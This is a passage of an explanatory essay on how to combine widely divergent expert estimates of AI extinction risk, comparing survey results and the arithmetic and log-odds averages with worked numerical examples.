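# Divergent AI risk estimates: rival world models or noisy evidence about one quantity?

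## How far AI risk estimates diverge, and why the choice of average matters

An AI risk estimate, which journalists and researchers often call p(doom), is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Published figures run from practically zero to near certainty. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, regards any number as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had earlier summarized his estimate as effectively zero. Many well-known people give figures in between. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and the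 Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, though Hinton added that anybody who gives such a figure is reporting a gut feeling.

Someone who wants to act on these numbers without choosing one expert has to pool them, combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The obvious method is to average them, but there are two reasonable ways to average probabilities, and when the estimates are this far apart, the results can differ tenfold or more. Both calculations are correct, but which one is appropriate depends on why people disagree.

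### What the surveys found

A handful of quotable people makes a poor sample. Surveys do better, though each has its own slant.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments on short-term questions. They debated one another, and few changed their minds. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the raw data contain answers from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters,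 and concern about AI is common in that movement.

Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed a much larger group in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI venues and made up about 15% of the people contacted. Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, which differed slightly in wording.

The people who work on AI risk give estimates at the high end of the range. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leading figures in AI safety and extinction risk research, polled their guests, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

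The newest large survey is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. This wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' medians in pairs, one assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and the other assuming rapid progress.

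| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 (88) | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 (29) | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI advances | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (655) | The same | 100 years | 5% |
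| AI researchers, 2023 (661) | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Summit guests, 2026 (59) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | The same | 2100 | 10% |

In the XPT, the median estimates of superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight, but individual estimates within each group varied far more. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two gave far lower ones.

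The researchers who answered in 2023 were just as divided. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that they ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority of high answers pulled it up. The summit guests' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%.

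Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 large language models. Their answers clustered tightly, with nine in ten between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that the models reached independent judgements, since their training data probably include the published human figures. It would therefore be a mistake to count their answers as 241 independent estimates.

### Some of the spread is not disagreement

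The table mixes several questions. Part of the distance between, say, 0.38% and 25% would remain if everybody held identical beliefs.

Most of the difference between an AI risk forecast for this decade and one for the century comes from the deadline. The XPT superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, a 3,800-fold increase from the first date to the last. The AI experts' medians for the same dates were 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%.

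The questions also covered different events. A person who expects humanity to survive but permanently lose control of its future should give a low answer in the XPT, which covered only extinction, and a high one to Grace and colleagues, who included disempowerment. At least one summit guest held nearly that view, putting extinction below 10% but adding a significant chance of disempowerment. The summit question also left the cause open. Another guest was thinking of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, as an indirect effect of technology, so the 25% is only loosely an AI risk estimate. The LEAP event is milder than extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive.

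Estimates also depend on the conditions that forecasters are told to assume. In the LEAP figures, the experts' median for 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put almost the same question as Grace and colleagues to the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people lay in the 40–60% range. The added assumption may explain some of this high median, but the audience may explain more, since these people had chosen to attend a talk on a book with that title.

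Figures in the news often lack such details or lose them when repeated. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Pooling these three numbers would not give the probability of any specific event.

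Still, differences between questions cannot explain the spread within a single survey. The 1,321 researchers all read the same question in the same season, and their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The XPT superforecasters considered the same event and deadline, and their estimates spanned eleven orders of magnitude. Some respondents will have interpreted the wording differently, especially "disempowerment", but extinction by 2100 leaves little room for that. A large disagreement remains, which pooling has to deal with.

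### Probability, odds and log-odds

The two averages measure the distance between estimates on different scales. On the probability scale, the distance from 0.01% to 0.1% is tiny and the distance from 50% to 60% is large. This scale suits some purposes, such as calculating expected loss. If a catastrophe would cause a fixed loss, the expected loss is proportional to the probability of the catastrophe, so an extra tenth of a percentage point adds the same small amount whether the starting probability is low or high.

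Odds measure something else. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and 5% has odds of 1 to 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds run from minus infinity for an impossible event, through zero at 50%, to plus infinity for a certain one. For small probabilities, each tenfold change moves the log-odds by about 2.3 units, so the superforecasters' estimates, which span eleven orders of magnitude, cover roughly 25 units.

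The same is true at the top of the scale. Scribner quotes Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Field at 99%, a gap of less than one percentage point. But Yampolskiy's odds are 9,999 to 1 and Field's are 99 to 1, about a hundredfold difference, and the log-odds are 9.2 and 4.6. Yampolskiy's estimate expresses far more certainty than Field's, and only the log-odds scale shows how much more.

Each scale has its average. Suppose *n* people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The arithmetic pool, also known as the linear pool, is the weighted average of the probabilities:

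arithmetic pool = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The log-odds pool starts from the weighted average of the individual log-odds, here called L, and turns it back into a probability:

L = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

log-odds pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

With equal weights, this is the same as multiplying all the odds together and taking the *n*th root, so many writers call it the geometric mean of odds. A survey mean, such as the researchers' 16.2%, is an arithmetic pool with equal weights.

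### Five forecasters

Take five people whose estimates cover roughly the published range, and weight them equally.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |

The five probabilities add up to 150.11%, so their arithmetic pool, or mean, is 30.0%. Their log-odds add up to −16.12 and average −3.22, which is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 25, or a probability of 3.8%. The median is 5%.

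The same five opinions yield 30% or 3.8%, a nearly eightfold difference, depending on the average. A government that treats any risk above 10% as an emergency would declare one at 30% but not at 3.8%.

Different forecasters also drive the two results. The two most worried forecasters supply 145 of the 150 percentage points averaged in the arithmetic pool. If the other three had all said zero, the pool would still be 29%. In the log-odds pool, the 5% and the 95% cancel exactly and the 50% adds zero, so only the sceptics' estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% move the result away from 50%.

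Small revisions show the same thing. If the most sceptical forecaster moves from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic pool falls by two thousandths of a percentage point, while the log-odds pool drops from 3.8% to 1.6%. If the most worried forecaster instead moves from 95% to 99%, the arithmetic pool rises from 30.0% to 30.8% and the log-odds pool rises from 3.8% to 5.2%. At 99.99%, the pools reach 31.0% and 12.2%. The log-odds pool is sensitive to extreme confidence in either direction, while the arithmetic pool barely changes when a probability already close to 0% or 100% moves closer.

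The log-odds pool uses odds because geometric means of probabilities can fail to add up to 100%. For these five people, the geometric mean is 1.9% for the probability that the catastrophe will happen and 47.3% for the probability that it will not, which add up to only 49%. Rescaling the two to add up to 100% gives 3.8% for the catastrophe, the same as the log-odds pool.

An answer of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single one makes the log-odds pool zero whatever the other answers are. If a survey contains both a 0% and a 100%, as the 2023 survey does, the pool is undefined. Seven of the XPT's superforecasters and experts answered zero on AI extinction by 2100. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which compares several averages of the XPT forecasts, leaves the zeros out and so excludes the most sceptical participants. The alternative is to replace each zero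 with a tiny number, but the result then depends on the number. If a sixth forecaster in the example says zero, the arithmetic pool becomes 25%. The log-odds pool becomes 0.7% if the analyst replaces the zero with one in a million, 0.02% with one in a quadrillion, and 3.8% if the analyst drops the answer.

The choice of average matters little when estimates lie close together. For estimates of 20%, 30% and 40%, the arithmetic pool is 30.0% and the log-odds pool is 29.3%. Even for the two XPT medians, 0.38% and 3%, the pools are 1.7% and 1.1%. The gap becomes large when estimates spread over several orders of magnitude. For AI, the arithmetic pool is usually the higher one, because it is at least as high as the log-odds pool whenever all the estimates are below 50%.

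Survey reports tend to lead with the median, which avoids the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds. Converting probabilities to log-odds doesn't change their order, so the middle forecaster is the same on both scales. But the median ignores how far away the other forecasts are. In the example, it stays at 5% whether the top forecaster says 51% or 99.99%.

### Three explanations of the spread

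People's estimates could differ this much for three reasons. They may be rival hypotheses, in which case Yampolskiy and LeCun are reasoning from different world models (connected sets of assumptions about how AI and society will develop), and only one model is roughly right. Or the estimates may be noisy readings of the same evidence, with everybody having seen much the same facts and arguments, and errors of judgement or reporting scattering the answers around the number that the evidence supports. Or people may hold separate evidence, like witnesses who each saw a different part of an accident. Each explanation calls for a different way of combining the estimates. For rival hypotheses, the natural candidate is the arithmetic pool, with each estimate weighted by the probability that its hypothesis is true. For noise, it is the log-odds pool, provided the errors are of similar size on the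 log-odds scale. Separate evidence has to be added up, which neither average does. More than one explanation can also hold at once, for instance if forecasters fall into two camps with different world models and the members of each camp scatter around their own centre.

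## Estimates as rival hypotheses: the case for averaging probabilities

If AI risk estimates are rival hypotheses, an outsider can combine them without a theory of expertise, because arithmetic averaging follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

### Why one correct model leads to an average

Suppose one ball in 1,000 is red in one bag, and half the balls are red in a second bag. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose a bag and draws a ball from it. Over 1,000 rounds, about 500 draws come from each bag, yielding on average 0.5 red balls from the first and 250 from the second. The chance of red is therefore 25.05%, the arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 50%. The log-odds pool of the same two numbers is 3.1%, and anyone who sold bets on red at that price would quickly lose money.

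The general rule is the law of total probability. Let M₁ to Mₙ be models of which exactly one is right, and let C be the catastrophe. C can happen with M₁ being right, or with M₂ being right, and so on. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. The probability of each case is the probability that the model is right, multiplied by the probability of C if it is:

P(C) = P(M₁) × P(C | M₁) + P(M₂) × P(C | M₂) + … + P(Mₙ) × P(C | Mₙ)

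Here P(C | M₁) means the probability of C if M₁ is right. If each forecaster reports this probability for a different model, and each forecaster's weight is the probability that their model is right, the formula is the arithmetic pool. A probability calculated this way is called a mixture.

Statisticians call the method Bayesian model averaging. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains that one forecast in a set is the best, nobody knows which, and the weights express that uncertainty. In its account, the weights come from how well each model forecast the data in a training period. There is no such period for human extinction, so the weights for AI risk estimates have to come from judgement.

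*Local Prediction Pools* (2021) describes how the statisticians Johnson and West reached the same formula another way. They start with a decision maker who learns from experts' forecasts. If the decision maker assumes that the outcome will be drawn from one expert's forecast, with a given chance for each expert, the result is an arithmetic pool. This assumption is a slightly different form of the earlier one, that one expert is right.

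Much of the argument over AI risk estimates goes back to an online debate in 2021. Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, had recommended averaging log-odds by default. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, agreed but wrote that the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is exactly right if only one of the estimates is correct and you don't know which. He thought this case unusual, because every estimate normally carries some evidence about the answer.

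The philosopher Toby Ord thought the exception mattered more often, partly because he was thinking of probabilities used in expected-value calculations. He often pictured the true probability as one of the reported numbers, picked at random. In one of his examples, two surveyors estimate the chance that a holiday flat will collapse tonight, and one says 50% while the other says 0.00000000001%. Pooling their log-odds gives about one in three million, which would make the flat seem safe. Ord would not sleep there, because the first surveyor may well be right, and averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives 25%.

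Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes this case most explicitly. Mennen describes a situation in which one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the other experts add nothing useful, and you have no idea which expert is the good one, even after hearing all the numbers. In that situation, the right approach is to average the probabilities. Mennen also claimed that averaging log-odds is never correct and called it senseless, though he later took back that word because the method has a good forecasting record.

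The choice of average has already made a sixfold difference to one AI risk figure. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on AI forecasts, Bates turned experts' probabilities for successive steps towards catastrophe into a distribution of possible risks. Averaging that distribution in log-odds gave a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Critics answered that the headline figure should be the arithmetic mean, 9.7%. Bates's main point was that any single mean misleads, and that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But if we live in one of several possible worlds, the law of total probability applies and the overall risk is 9.7%. The total can be that high even if most of the possible worlds are fairly safe, because a dangerous minority accounts for most of the risk.

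### Three outcomes that fail to add up

Mennen's best-known argument against averaging log-odds doesn't depend on any world model. In its example, exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen, and three experts disagree about which is most likely.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
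| Arithmetic pool | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Log-odds pool of each event | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 97.4% |

For event A the experts' odds are 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 2.1, a probability of 32.5%, and B and C have the same pooled probability. One of the three events is certain to happen, but the pooled probabilities add up to 97.4%. Log-odds pooling also gives 67.5% for "A or B", while its probabilities for A and for B add up to 65%.

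The 2.6-point gap is small, but it grows with the disagreement. Two forecasters might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 41%, with one giving extinction 40% and permanent disempowerment 1%, and the other reversing those numbers. The log-odds pool gives 7.6% for each outcome, or about 15% in total, but it gives 41% when applied to their estimates for catastrophe as a whole. The arithmetic pool gives 20.5% for each outcome, which adds up to the same 41% it gives for catastrophe as a whole.

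Sevilla at first counted Mennen's example against averaging log-odds, then changed his mind. In *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* he pools the odds for all three events at once. The experts' odds are 2:1:1, 1:2:1 and 1:1:2, and their geometric mean is 1:1:1, which gives each event a probability of one third. The mismatch appears only if B and C are combined as "not A" before pooling.

Sevilla argues that the problem is lumping B and C together as "not A", which causes trouble for Bayesian updating in general. How strongly a piece of evidence counts for or against A depends on how likely B and C were relative to each other. A reader of the post gave the example of a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and lands heads. Two people who each thought there was a 50% chance that the coin was fair can update in opposite directions on this toss. If the alternative they had in mind was two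 heads, the toss is evidence against a fair coin, but if it was two tails, the toss proves the coin is fair. Sevilla concludes that, because the effect of evidence on "A or not A" isn't well defined without more information, it is unfair to judge a pooling method by whether its results stay the same when outcomes are lumped together.

Mennen answered that if the method pools the three probabilities together so that they add up to 1, A gets 32.5% when the experts are asked only about A, and 33.3% when they are also asked about B and C. Asking about the alternatives can only raise A's probability, so an analyst could predict the revision before asking and should have made it already. In the comments on Sevilla's post, Mennen also considered a defense of the log-odds pool, that it assumes equal starting probabilities for all outcomes, but the defense failed when he tried it on continuous quantities.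 He attributes the inconsistency to the experts' different views about what happens if A does not occur.

Sevilla's repair makes the probabilities add up, but the pooled result then depends on how the outcomes are listed. For the two forecasters who both put catastrophe at 41%, it gives 8.8% for extinction, 8.8% for disempowerment and therefore 17.7% for catastrophe, less than half the figure on which they agree. Surveys do not share a single list of outcomes for AI, so a pool that changes with the list is awkward to use. Mennen is right on this point. But one expert's numbers, copied unchanged, would also add up, so this property is only weak support for the arithmetic pool. The positive case for it has to come from the law of total probability, which justifies the pool only if several things are true of the forecasters.

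### Models that overlap or leave something out

Averaging probabilities is appropriate only if the models are mutually exclusive. Sevilla accepts averaging in that case and gives the example of someone estimating when transformative AI will arrive. This person makes one forecast assuming that it will grow out of methods like those behind today's language models, and another assuming that it will come from emulated beings. The final estimate is the average of the two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each route.

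Forecasters rarely divide neatly into rival hypotheses. Two of them may agree about how fast AI will improve and whether its makers can control it, and differ only about how governments will react. Treating them as separate hypotheses counts their shared assumptions twice. A survey mean also weights each model by how many respondents hold it. If 95 sceptics share one model and say 0.1%, and five worried people share another and say 50%, the mean is 2.6%. An outsider who finds the two models equally plausible should say 25%. The survey mean is the right mixture only if each model's share of respondents matches the probability that it is true, and the way surveys recruit gives little reason to expect this.

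The numbers don't even show which people share a model. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a high estimate can mean either that the world can't prevent a catastrophe or that it can but won't. Two people could both say 80% and disagree completely about what to do.

The models also have to cover all the possibilities, so that their weights add up to 100%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI doom. As the terms are usually used, people face risk when they can list the possibilities and attach probabilities to them, and uncertainty when they cannot. An outsider might reasonably reserve some weight for futures that neither camp has imagined. Suppose they reserve 20% and split the other 80% equally between models at 0.1% and 50%. The known models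 then contribute about 20 percentage points and the unknown futures contribute between 0 and 20 more, so the answer lies between about 20% and 40%. Taking a plain average of the published numbers hides this range, because it amounts to assuming that the unimagined futures are, on average, as dangerous as the imagined ones.

### What a number reveals about the person who gives it

Mennen's condition was that you still have no idea who is right "even after seeing the probabilities". One critic's hypothetical example shows why this condition matters. Ten people estimate the chance that a lottery ticket with random numbers will win. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The average is about 1%, and anyone who relied on it would spend far too much on tickets.

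A reply beneath *Average probabilities, not log odds* conceded the point for lotteries, where people know the true chance fairly well, and suggested something like a trimmed median instead. It then described a case with the same ten numbers, in which people estimate the chance that you will be infected within a year by a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and the size of a typical virus genome, and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The tenth person has the best answer this time, but nobody could tell this case from the lottery by the numbers alone.

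Mennen himself answered such counterexamples more generally, saying he had never claimed that averaging probabilities is always appropriate, only that it is often reasonable, whereas averaging log-odds never is. This defence is incomplete, because averaging probabilities can be far less accurate than averaging log-odds. In the lottery, averaging log-odds gives about one in 20 million, which is five times too high, while averaging probabilities gives an answer a million times too high.

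The mistake in the lottery example is the equal weights, and the mixture formula still holds. Somebody who gives a one-in-ten chance of winning has shown that they don't understand lotteries, so their estimate should then get much less weight. The tenth person's estimate adds at least as much to the mixture as everybody else's combined unless its weight is below one in ten million. A weight that small is defensible for a lottery because the rules are public. It would be absurd to be that sure that Hinton or Amodei has misunderstood AI, so the lottery example doesn't justify discarding the high AI risk estimates.

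The same problem does affect them in milder forms. Critics of Ord's surveyor example replied that hardly any building on the rental market has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, so the figure itself casts doubt on the surveyor. An analyst might likewise trust a survey respondent less for answering 0% or 100% on AI extinction. But a more extreme number is not always a bolder claim, as another of Mennen's examples shows. Suppose someone will toss a coin 20 times. One expert gives every possible sequence of heads and tails the same chance, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's number is much closer to 50%, but it implies remarkable inside knowledge. How bold a claim is depends on what probability a sensible person would have started with, and people also disagree about that starting point for AI.

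Averaging also faces a formal obstacle, which Zhang illustrates with two weather apps in *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement*. The philosophers Gallow and Bradley proved independently that nobody can coherently do three things that each seem sensible: trust either app when it is the only one they have checked, take a weighted average once they have checked both, and expect the apps to disagree sometimes. Suppose the highest chance of rain that either app ever gives is 90%, and the first app gives it. If you trust that app alone, your probability is 90%. The second app never goes higher, so averaging can only keep your probability at 90% or lower it. Your expected probability after checking the second app is therefore below 90%, unless that app also gives 90% every time. Coherence requires it to equal your current 90%, so the two apps must agree whenever one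 gives that figure. The same reasoning then applies to the next-highest figure, and so on down, until the apps can never disagree.

Someone who sees AI risk estimates as rival hypotheses avoids this problem by giving up the first habit. On that view, it is wrong to adopt Yampolskiy's 99.99% just because you haven't heard from anyone else yet, since his model may be wrong. That seems right, but it means that people who average experts' probabilities cannot also say they would defer to any one of those experts alone.

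### How new evidence moves a mixture of two camps

The weights should also respond to events. Suppose a sceptical camp puts the risk at 0.1% and a worried camp puts it at 50%. With equal weights, the mixture is 25.05%, as with the two bags. Now suppose something happens in AI development that is four times as likely under the worried camp's model as under the sceptics'.

By Bayes' rule, the new odds between the models are the old odds multiplied by this likelihood ratio. Even odds become 4 to 1, so the worried camp's weight rises from 50% to 80%. An observation four times as likely on the sceptics' model would instead raise the sceptics' weight to 80%.

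| Observation | Weight of sceptical camp (0.1%) | Weight of worried camp (50%) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% | 25.05% |
| Four times likelier on the worried camp's model | 20% | 80% | 40.02% |
| Four times likelier on the sceptical camp's model | 80% | 20% | 10.08% |

The mixture has moved 15 points up or down, but nobody in either camp has changed their estimate. They had no reason to if the observation bears only on which model is right, and not on how likely the catastrophe is under either model. Similarly, if you see that the bag is the heavier of the two, you may learn which bag it is, but the share of red balls inside stays the same.

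A pool with fixed weights can therefore miss important news. An analyst who kept averaging the two camps equally would stay at 25% after either event. A log-odds pool with fixed weights would stay at 3.1%, despite having a well-known updating property, external Bayesianity. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, argue that a group should revise its pooled probabilities by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that individuals follow when they get new evidence. A mixture obeys this rule only if its weights change along with the forecasts. Mennen likewise says that if one expert thought an event twice as likely as another did, and the event happens, the first expert's weight relative to the second's should double. The weights in *Local Prediction Pools* can also depend on other variables, so an analyst could tie the two camps' weights to some measure of AI progress.

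The outsider's starting weights matter a great deal. Someone who began by giving the worried camp only 10% would have a mixture of 5.1% before the alarming observation and 15.5% after it, triple the earlier estimate but still far below 40%. Repeated evidence would reduce this difference. With equal starting weights, three reassuring observations in a row, each four times as likely on the sceptics' model regardless of the earlier ones, would lower the mixture to 0.9%. Three alarming ones would raise it to 49%, and more evidence of this kind could not raise it above 50%, the probability that the worried camp's model implies.

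### Hedgehogs and foxes

All of this assumes that forecasters report what follows from their own model. Many instead allow for the chance that those who disagree with them are right, and report a number that already includes some averaging.

Sevilla suggests averaging probabilities for hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, and taking the geometric mean of odds for foxes, who draw on many. The terms come from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, by way of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting. Sevilla concedes that averaging probabilities is better when experts start from radically different assumptions and do not hedge against one another's arguments. He prefers the geometric mean for foxes, who give all-things-considered views, but admits that he is relying on intuition and that this makes a poor argument.

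Hinton has given both kinds of estimate. In 2024 he said that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%, but that taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows would make it 10% to 20%. News reports usually give the lower range, while the list compiled by If Anyone Builds It gives only "more than 50 percent". Averaging 50% with a sceptic's 0.1% gives about 25%, but using 15%, the middle of Hinton's lower range, gives about 7.5%. The second average counts the sceptics twice, because Hinton had already adjusted for their views.

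If both sides hedge equally, the arithmetic average doesn't change. For example, if each camp gives the other's model a weight of a quarter, the sceptics report 12.6% and the worried camp 37.5%, and the average is still 25.05%. One-sided hedging does distort the average, and people with alarming views quite possibly feel more pressure to defer to the majority than people with reassuring ones. Hinton's remark fits that pattern, but a single remark is weak evidence for it.

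Other published estimates are equally mixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that doom is 70% likely and that people who put it below about 20% are "being very unreasonable". He sounds committed to a single model. Jan Leike of Anthropic accepted a range of 10% to 90%. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Leike and Legg seem to hold several models and not to have decided how to weight them.

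For estimates near 0% or 100%, an outsider can check for hedging without interviewing the forecaster. A hedged estimate cannot be lower than the weight the forecaster gives to the rival model multiplied by the risk in that model. The median superforecaster in the XPT put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If that forecaster had allowed even a 1% chance that a model with a 50% risk is right, the estimate would have been at least 0.5%. Yampolskiy's 99.99% likewise leaves a weight of at most about one in 10,000 for a model with a 0.1% risk. Forecasters at both extremes are therefore either reporting from inside one model or almost certain that their opponents are wrong. Either way they have hardly hedged, so the arithmetic pool is a reasonable choice for their estimates, with weights that the outsider has to supply.

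The check doesn't help with the many answers between 5% and 30%. A person who says 15% may have a world model in which AI is moderately dangerous, or may be a fox who has weighed a frightening model against a reassuring one and reports the mixture. If most of these answers are mixtures, the people who gave them are all estimating the same quantity, the overall risk across all the models, and they differ because they weight the models differently. "The fox who said 15% is right" is then no longer a rival hypothesis about how AI will develop, so the law of total probability gives no reason to average that number with the others.

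## Estimates as noisy readings of the same evidence: the case for averaging log-odds

If most forecasters draw on many considerations rather than one theory, and have read much the same material, they are all trying to estimate the same probability, the one that the evidence supports. Their estimates then differ the way repeated measurements do, and averaging them should cancel much of the error. Whether to average probabilities or log-odds depends on how the errors are distributed.

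### A model of the errors

Let ℓᵢ be the log-odds that person *i* reports. The noise model splits it into two parts:

ℓᵢ = θ + eᵢ

Here θ (theta) is the log-odds that the shared evidence supports, and eᵢ is the person's error. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. For any given θ, the probability density of the whole set of *n* reports is then proportional to

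exp(−[(ℓ₁ − θ)² + … + (ℓₙ − θ)²] / 2σ²)

The usual statistical estimate is the θ that makes the reports most probable, which is the θ with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives (ℓ₁ − θ) + … + (ℓₙ − θ) = 0, so θ is the plain average of the reported log-odds. Converting this average back into a probability gives the log-odds pool.

The arithmetic pool gives the wrong answer under the same assumptions. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Half the forecasters overstate the odds tenfold and report 9.2%, and the other half understate them tenfold and report 0.1%. Averaging their log-odds gives exactly 1%, but averaging their probabilities gives 4.6%. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't remove this error, because each overstated report is about eight percentage points too high, while an understated one can be at most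 one point too low.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect errors of this kind. In log-odds form, a person's final view is the sum of their starting log-odds and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, therefore interpret log-odds pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. Someone who overrates some evidence and underrates the rest makes many small errors that add up on this scale, and if those errors are independent, their sum tends towards a normal distribution. The argument is weaker if one or two judgements, such as whether people could control an AI smarter than themselves, largely determine the answer.

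*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when various combination rules are exactly right. Log-odds pooling is right for reports that repeat the same evidence. In one example, a system fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test run and 18 of 20 in another. Each run yields a probability distribution for the system's failure rate, and the geometric pool of the two is the same distribution that a single run with 15 failures in 20 would yield. This is sensible if the runs may have shared many of their tasks. If all the tasks were different, the evidence amounts to 30 failures in 40, and the pool understates how much evidence there is.

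An average of noisy readings is still uncertain. The five forecasts in the earlier example (0.01%, 0.1%, 5%, 50% and 95%) have log-odds with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so their average of −3.2 has a standard error of 2.2. The pooled probability is 3.8%, and one standard error on either side gives a range of 0.4% to 27%.

Because of this uncertainty, the best estimate of θ may not be the best probability to act on. One critic of log-odds pooling made the point with a single forecaster, whose pooled estimate is just the original report, noise included. Suppose a person whose odds are always off by a factor of ten, equally often in either direction, reports 1%. The evidence then supports either 9.2% or 0.1%, and a listener who knows nothing else should settle on the mean of the two, 4.6%. Similar reasoning for the five forecasters gives about 13% instead of 3.8%, if the listener starts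 with no view about θ and treats the remaining uncertainty as normally distributed. With 500 forecasters spread just as widely around the same average, it gives 3.9%. The noise model therefore supports the plain log-odds pool only for a large group, in which errors can largely cancel.

### Does the evidence support any one number?

The model also assumes that θ exists. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that θ does not exist for AI catastrophe. A probability is canonical, in the essay's sense, if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach nearly the same value from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it and make the frameworks' estimates converge.

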